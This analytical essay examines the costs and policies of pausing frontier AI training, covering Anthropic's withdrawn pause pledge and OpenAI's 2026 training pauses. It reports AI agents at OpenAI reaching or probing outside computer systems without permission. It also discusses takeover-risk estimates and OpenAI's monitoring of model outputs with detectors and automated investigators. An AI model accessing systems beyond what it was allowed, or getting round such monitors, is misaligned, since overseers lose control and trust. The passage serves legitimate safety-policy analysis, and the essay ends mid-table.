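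Delay becomes more expensive once AI does much of the research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this with a rule of the form

rate of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(compute used for research)

In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. By the end, the model is ten times as productive at research and growth in compute has multiplied the pace by another 2.8, so progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start. One month then brings as much progress as more than two years at the original pace.

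A leader with a three-month lead can stop for about three months before a rival on the same path catches up, whether it stops early or late. But stopping too long has worse consequences near the end. If the leader stops for four months then, it ends up one month behind its rival, which by that point is an enormous gap in capability.

### What six weeks cost

A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, about as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, spends about $4.6 billion in six weeks. If it divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, half of that, or $2.3 billion, goes to research. One final training run might cost a tenth to a quarter of the research share, or roughly $230 million to $580 million.

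The developer owes the $4.6 billion whether or not it trains, so none of it is an extra cost of pausing. It can't save much by ending the contract, either. Even under the flexible SpaceX contract, whose terms Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic would pay about $3.7 billion during the 90-day notice period.

The developer therefore loses whatever the chips would have produced, but can recover some of that loss by using them to serve customers. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive used made-up round numbers in which $50 billion of compute for customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, the chips set aside for the delayed run could earn $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion in six weeks.

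That only works if customers are waiting and the chips suit them. Gan cites Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market debut, for evidence on both points. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between uses, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. It also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with unsuitable leased hardware. A developer could gain quite a lot from a short pause if it has a long queue of customers, but almost nothing if it already has spare capacity.

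A pause also delays revenue from the next model. If that model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay puts off about $1.4 billion. Most of that may come in eventually, but some customers may move to a rival with a better model. Kahn also points out that Anthropic's fixed commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. Patel told Amodei that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. If he's right, most of the cost of a pause wouldn't show up in the accounts until after the first quarter or so.

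Investors didn't seem alarmed when Anthropic delayed its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. It's hard to know how much of the rise was due to the delay, because rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption might have raised the price on their own. At most, the rise suggests that investors thought a six-week delay would cost this company little at that moment.

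Anthropic also had enough cash to pay its bills through a six-week pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, reports $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The share sale in November then raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Six weeks of compute, at $4.6 billion, is about 3.5% of the $131 billion.

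### Why more compute can make a pause harder

Amodei told Patel why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as its own forecasts of AI progress might justify. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them long before it knows what it will earn. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue reached $800 billion instead, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion by then, a quarter of what the compute would cost.

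Patel replied that the extra compute would be worth having if a competitor was buying it. Amodei agreed it would bring some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also argued that each extra dollar of research compute is worth less than the last, so a company that has already spent $50 billion may do better to spend the next $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

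A pause can cause the same problem as an optimistic forecast, because revenue arrives later than the company planned while its bills are still due on schedule. Suppose a six-week delay moved a company's whole revenue curve back by six weeks. If revenue was growing tenfold a year, it would be 23% below plan on any given date, a bigger shortfall than the 20% in Amodei's bankruptcy example. If it was growing threefold, it would be 12% below plan. Delaying one model would reduce revenue by less, since the company could keep selling its existing models.

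So two developers with the same amount of compute may not be equally able to pause. A developer that ordered compute for a middling forecast can probably cope with a late model, while one that ordered for its best case may need every model to arrive on time. Buying aggressively is one way to get a compute lead, but it leaves the developer less able to use that lead to pause.

Anthropic's position has changed since the interview. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash on hand, and notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter. It can easily afford a six-week pause, but a year without a better model would be harder to afford, because it would need growing revenue to pay for the capacity it has ordered.

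### How much safety extra time might buy

The case for spending a lead depends on how much the extra time would reduce risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes scenarios that differ in political will for safety and in the time available to work on it. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, and Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. Less ambitious plans provide one to three years, or two to nine months. In Plan E, there is hardly any dedicated safety effort, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 75%.

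Greenblatt puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, he thinks the risk would still be high, at perhaps 20%. He expects that a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would substantially lower the risk, but he doesn't think such a lead is likely.

The halving of risk with three months of lead time can't be attributed to the lead alone. Greenblatt describes the scenario with Anthropic in front as optimistic, and a world like that may be safer for other reasons. Comparing the plans raises a similar problem, since political will varies along with the time available. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that a lead of a few months leaves a great deal of danger even if the leader uses all of it. No top American developer currently leads the others by years.

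A developer can use a compute lead without stopping. Greenblatt suggests that the side with more compute could match the compute its rival uses for capabilities and put the rest into safety. By the December 2025 estimates, OpenAI could have moved about 160,000 H100-equivalents of its research compute to safety work and still matched Anthropic's research compute with the rest.

Greenblatt expects this to allow only a moderate slowdown, because progress may be very fast by the time slowing down matters most. Even cutting research compute to a fifth or a tenth might not gain much calendar time. Under Gan's square-root rule, a cut that large would slow progress by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so work that would have taken three months would take about seven to nine and a half.

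Developers can also get more compute for safety research by taking it from customers, without slowing development. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research lowers that to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the figures themselves.

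The comparison is different for a developer that spends most of its compute on research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Suppose all of that is capability research, and the company wants another five percentage points for safety. Taking them from research would slow progress by about 3.5%, while taking them from customers would cut the compute that serves them by almost a fifth. For a company like this, slowing down a little may be the less damaging way to free compute for safety.

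### Whether a leader would spend its lead

A leader may prefer to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the leader only wants to win and has no other use for its spare capability. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Their finding that a big enough discount makes a developer almost perfectly safe depends on a fixed prize for winning. It no longer strictly holds if the developer also values better AI for its own sake or wants it sooner.

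Developers do have financial reasons to protect a lead. Patel argued in the interview that a developer's profit margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. On that view, a company that gives up half its lead loses a good part of its income. Amodei disagreed. He expects AI to end up like cloud computing, with three or four large companies that all make money, and he thinks models differ enough in their strengths for several to keep their customers. If he's right, losing first place would reduce a company's income much less than Patel suggests, so pausing would cost less too.

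*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers some support for the view that leaders would slow down if they felt safe. It compares AI labs that race with labs that follow a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two cases, so most of the dangerous speed in the model comes from rivalry and very little from impatience. When one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals also slow, but not all the way to that pace. A developer that pauses would therefore lose less ground than if its rivals kept working at full speed.

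I would not put much weight on the 90% figure as evidence about real companies. The model's labs ignore revenue from customers when they decide how fast to go, so the model omits the main commercial reason for keeping a lead. The strength of the contest was also fitted so that racing labs put half their compute into research. If real labs do that partly because better AI systems sell, the fitted value overstates rivalry by including some of the effect of revenue.

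Anthropic's filing for investors suggests the opposite. According to Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps to slow down only if the rest of the industry did. A month later, however, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run, so the filing didn't fully predict its actions.

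There is a reasonable argument for keeping a lead for now, because a developer that pauses too early may have no lead left when a pause would do the most good. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for making advanced AI safe, considers pausing as soon as people might lose the ability to control smarter systems. It concludes that the total risk is probably lower if developers accept some of that danger and keep more time for later, when people prepare to hand work over to AI.

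A developer can say at every stage that it is saving its lead for a later pause, and outsiders can't tell whether it intends to pause or just wants to stay ahead. It could make its intentions easier to judge by saying in advance which capabilities would make it stop and what would have to be true before it resumed. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

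## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal in February 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was central to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the promise with narrower commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

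### What the 2023 policy promised

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels US laboratories use for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to secure it against theft by criminals. Before anyone could use it, expert testers would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from it.

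Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more training compute, so the pledge also covered improving models without bigger training runs.

Anthropic planned to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute, grew fourfold. It also planned to test every three months to catch other improvements. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for instance, warnings would begin at 100. A model that passed a test just below 100 units would be tested again just below 400, well before it reached 600.

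After a warning, training could continue if the next level's security was ready. Otherwise Anthropic would stop the run and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, the run would stay stopped until the security was ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", and to keep its existing models available to partners during one.

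Anthropic intended to do all this regardless of what its competitors did. A footnote ruled out citing other companies' dangerous models to justify its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, the company wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

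Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. It could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle. But Anthropic didn't present the policy as conditional. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still opened by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

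Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, including programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, the company says it could implement these safeguards alone at a reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined and came to doubt that any company could meet them alone.

### What replaced it

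Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic doesn't promise to take the industry-wide measures on its own.

| Once AI systems can... | Anthropic alone will... | Every frontier developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | make a strong case that users and thieves are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
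| help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier weapons | extend protections of that strength to more uses, and share threats and policy ideas with policymakers | make the same case to a higher standard, probably with security against state-backed theft |
| carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | report on its models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | make a strong case that its models won't do so |
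| automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | carry out specific security, monitoring and testing projects | make a strong case that neither top states, its own insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The two lists differ most for the most capable systems, where Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but can't make guarantees alone.

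Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. One is to build an internal testing program that finds more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic will grade its progress publicly, but the goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one doesn't stop training. The company says it will try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them.

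Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because competitors would create much of the same risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

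Williams and Freund note that Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards without weakening any it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

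The remaining commitments to delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They apply only once Anthropic has a highly capable model, or in the first case is about to have one. In version 3.0 that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic would then have to delay development and deployment in either of these situations:

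- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

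These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a dangerous model, OpenAI is a month behind, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how good its safeguards are. Neither commitment to delay applies in that case, however dangerous Anthropic's model is. Anthropic has to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it will rarely have that evidence because developers keep their best models to themselves for months.

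The first commitment also lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The 2023 pledge had no such limit. If Anthropic were three months ahead and considered a lead of less than a month insignificant, it could stop for about two months and then resume, even if it still had no good case for safety. The commitment is therefore a promise to use most of a lead for safety, which has some value if Anthropic has a lead.

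Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. The appendix doesn't name a decision-maker and says only that the company will often have to use its "best judgment". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the Risk Reports and any development plans that follow from them, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. If the argument about competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This internal approval is the main check in the OpenAI example above.

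Version 3.4, from July 2026, has the same three scenarios in the same words. The revisions since version 3.0 have changed some of the surrounding text:

- Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic might pause in other situations too. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This permits a voluntary delay like the one in November 2026, but doesn't require one.
- Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer.
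- Version 3.4 guaranteed the full, unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, where version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Fewer people may therefore be in a position to challenge a judgment about competitors.

Version 3.4 also redefined "highly capable", which determines when the appendix starts to apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Otherwise, the pace of AI progress must have doubled, or Anthropic must expect it to, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic specified that it would not count a case in which AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but only offset a slowdown, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement,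 but a company could hand over much of its research to AI before reaching that point.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main justification for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks repeated by Futurism, that stopping wouldn't "actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

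*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a longer defense that depends less on competition. Holden Karnofsky led work on the new version and had pushed for the change for about a year. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once Anthropic crossed them. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting models so much that the effect would be similar.

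He also thinks a pause at the threshold would fail as a warning. Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed little biological risk, but after more than nine months of work, including a large controlled trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. He argues that pausing on such unclear evidence would look like a false alarm, and that some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity.

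Karnofsky also objects that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Semafor quotes a board member on no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, uses nearly the same phrase.

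The new policy only partly solves the problem of distorted assessments. Under Appendix A, Anthropic could still trigger an expensive delay by concluding that its model is highly capable and that the company is well ahead, so it has a reason to doubt both. Having outsiders make those judgments would reduce the pressure more directly than weakening the consequences.

### Anthropic's position at the time

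Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, supports part of the company's argument. But the model doesn't imply that the race becomes more dangerous when one developer leaves, which is roughly the effect of a very long pause. With five teams at full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 83%. If the leader drops out, the second team takes over with the same average lead, and the chance stays at 83%. If the second team drops out, the leader can be more careful and the chance falls to 67%, while the departure of a team further back doesn't change it.

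So the argument depends on an assumption missing from the model, that Anthropic would be more careful than whoever took its place. In February 2026 that would probably have been OpenAI or Google DeepMind. By Epoch AI's central estimates for December, OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic and DeepMind about a third more. Both had adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. They may well have been less careful than Anthropic, but they were not obviously the most reckless developers, so the phrase about the "weakest protections" exaggerates the contrast.

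Anthropic's compute position also makes the conditions of the "in the lead" scenario hard to meet. Even if its models led by some measures, OpenAI and DeepMind had the hardware to catch up. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have had clear evidence that neither would soon match it.

Anthropic's finances support the case against a long pause. At the start of 2026, its annualized revenue was about $10 billion, or $2.5 billion a quarter, while its compute bill for the first quarter was about $3 billion. It needed growth or more money from investors to pay for compute alone. A pause of a year or more would have left it selling aging models against competitors with more compute.

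In its 2023 policy, Anthropic anticipated that a pause would strain its finances and promised to keep them ready for one. The governance commitments in version 3.0 of the policy don't include that promise. By the autumn, Anthropic had about $800 billion in compute commitments. A long pause is therefore hard for it to afford partly because of its own choices, though buying less compute would also have made it harder to keep up.

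Anthropic has a strong case against an open-ended pause but a much weaker one against a short pause. It could have replaced the old pledge with a promise to stop for, say, six weeks at each new threshold while outsiders examined the evidence. This would have limited the disadvantages of pausing while still attaching some consequence to reaching a threshold. In November, Anthropic chose to delay a training run for at least six weeks, though it had made no such promise.

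### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Much of the anger about version 3.0 concerned how employees had described the earlier versions, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples. When someone complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

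Hubinger later replied that he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy. He accepts, though, that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, says the company misjudged how the political environment would develop. He thinks the new commitments still have some value because outsiders will be able to check more of them.

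The right to revise the policy is a weak defense, because a policy that a board can amend is different from one that applies only if competitors cooperate, and in 2023 Anthropic rejected competitors' behavior as an excuse. The version 2 exception is a better defense, but Mowshowitz notes that it covered only cases where someone else reached a dangerous threshold first. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross such a threshold before anyone else does.

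Even so, the critics he quotes mostly don't think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should face consequences for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before the pledge forced a pause. He concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, and that outsiders have to decide how far they trust the company's leaders. His follow-up, *Dive Into The Details*, identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

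Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the withdrawal but became more positive. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the pledge and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and published more about the risks. They prefer the last, partly because they already thought a real pause was unlikely. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a worrying Risk Report won't attract the attention that a broken pledge would have. They also say that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

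They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the extra transparency. Eleven had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by then. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development pressures everyone to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was reporting a wider retreat, although competition could have caused that without Anthropic's example.

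Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for a few weeks later that year, but whether that contradicts his prediction depends on whether a few weeks is significant.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety". Her older complaint is that Anthropic focuses on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, which a pledge to pause wouldn't have fixed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about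 safety.

On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the pledge. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause. The statement is evidence of widespread distrust of the company, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model.

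Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.

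## OpenAI's training pauses between August and October 2026

OpenAI made a promise about slowing down five years before Anthropic did, and it applies in the opposite situation. In the OpenAI Charter (2018), OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

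OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice between August and October 2026, for 25 days in total. It did so to fix its security, not to help a rival.

### A promise for the developer that is behind

Only a rival that is ahead of OpenAI can meet the Charter's condition, so the promise doesn't require OpenAI to do anything while it leads. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a race, because a leader can be careful only if the developer behind it doesn't skip precautions to overtake it. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

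Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model illustrates how much such a promise could be worth. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.6 can maintain a safety level of only 0.5. If the leader were sure that the follower would stand aside, it could be completely safe, and the follower's expected payoff from letting the leader win would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. But the follower would be most tempted to break its promise once the leader had relied on it and slowed down, because it could then win with a safety level just under 0.7 and expect a payoff of almost 0.7.

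Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay mostly apply when it has a clear lead. Neither company's promise covers a near tie, roughly where the two stood in autumn 2026. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether Anthropic was careful enough to deserve its help.

If OpenAI stopped competing, its compute would probably be the most useful thing it could offer the leading developer. By Epoch AI's central estimate, OpenAI had more compute than any other developer in December 2025, and it would still owe its cloud providers for the capacity it had ordered. Letting the leader use those chips would help OpenAI pay them and might lengthen the leader's lead.

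In its August statement on slowing down, OpenAI refers to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It doesn't mention the Charter.

### What stopped and when

Both slowdowns followed security incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents reached or probed outside computer systems without permission. The August slowdown had another cause. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

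| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one |
| August 7 | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Work that met them |
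| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for customers, for two weeks, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no end date | Smaller training runs, other research and product work |
| Early September | – | OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | – |
| October 1 | – | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models restarted |

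OpenAI didn't give exact dates for the two-week pause, but some of the work had resumed by August 18, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones.

OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, in the first days of September, about four weeks after its warning (Fortune, 2026). So the August slowdown didn't keep the company from selling its next model for long. It probably delayed mainly the large run and whatever was to follow from it.

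The September pause was shorter, but it covered more. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese report on the restart, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models internally as well as training them. In early September, OpenAI had said that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If that output was in addition to the humans' own, and every agent stopped, research output would fall by three-quarters, and OpenAI would lose about eight days of progress in an 11-day pause. The real loss was probably smaller, since staff may have been able to use older models, but a day of this pause could easily have set research back more than a day of the August pause.

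During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, an aspiration for now.

OpenAI resumed frontier training after tightening security and cutting off internet access for it, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on October 23. By then the training had been running again for three weeks. It's unclear whether the restart included the large run OpenAI had put on hold in August, which matters a lot for judging how much the slowdown set OpenAI back.

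### What OpenAI says it cost

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't quantify either. Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, so even the highest estimate equals less than three hours of that spending.

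Engineers' time was a larger expense for the company. InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI told a quarter of the engineers on its production systems to stop building new features for a while and work on safety. Altman and Brockman write of "a real competitive cost" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30.

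The new monitoring may be the longest-lasting burden. OpenAI now requires it whenever its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. Small detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which need much more compute. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

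OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The effect on total research compute is smaller, because pretraining and many experiments don't involve running a model with tools. If half of OpenAI's research compute goes to inference that it has to monitor, monitoring adds 10% to the cost of the same research. If research gets half of the $50 billion, that comes to $2.5 billion a year.

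If OpenAI doesn't buy more compute, it has to do about 9% less research with what it has. By the formula Tadepalli used, that would slow its software progress by about 4%, or 15 days a year. If OpenAI had to monitor all of its research compute, it would lose about 29 days a year. Monitoring could therefore delay its progress each year by as much as the two pauses did in 2026.

### Why the same overhead weighs differently

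A percentage overhead seems fair to developers of every size. If two companies monitor the same share of their work, they lose the same proportion of their research compute, so the ratio of one's compute to the other's doesn't change. The overhead changes their relative position only if one monitors and the other doesn't.

How much that matters depends on the size of the lead. OpenAI had about 20% more research compute than Anthropic in December 2025. If OpenAI alone needed 10% more compute for monitoring, its advantage would fall to 9%. If the full 20% overhead applied to all of its research, the advantage would disappear. Alder, the hypothetical developer with three times its rival's compute, would still have 2.7 times as much after a 10% overhead. A company can take on this overhead alone if it has a large lead, but in a close race it has a reason to want its rivals to do the same.

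Some safety work also doesn't grow with the size of the fleet. Engineers have to design the detectors, isolate the research clusters and test both, whether a developer has 300,000 chips or a million. Suppose running the security tests and keeping the systems up to date takes 10,000 H100-equivalents at any developer. That would be about 1% of OpenAI's research compute in December 2025, and about 3% of SpaceXAI's if it also gave half its compute to research. A smaller developer might avoid some of this work by buying monitoring tools, but it would still need people to install and run them.

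Spare capacity probably matters more than either. A developer with idle chips can use them to monitor its models, while one that already uses every chip has to take the compute from research or customers. OpenAI ran short of compute in September even though it had one of the two largest fleets in the industry.

Around September 10, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect capacity for existing subscribers who were using Astra. Those subscribers kept their access, and the cheaper plans and the developer service stayed open. OpenAI was turning away some of its highest-paying individual customers while adding a permanent overhead to its research.

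### Whether OpenAI could afford the pauses

OpenAI was losing more money than it earned throughout 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating loss | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
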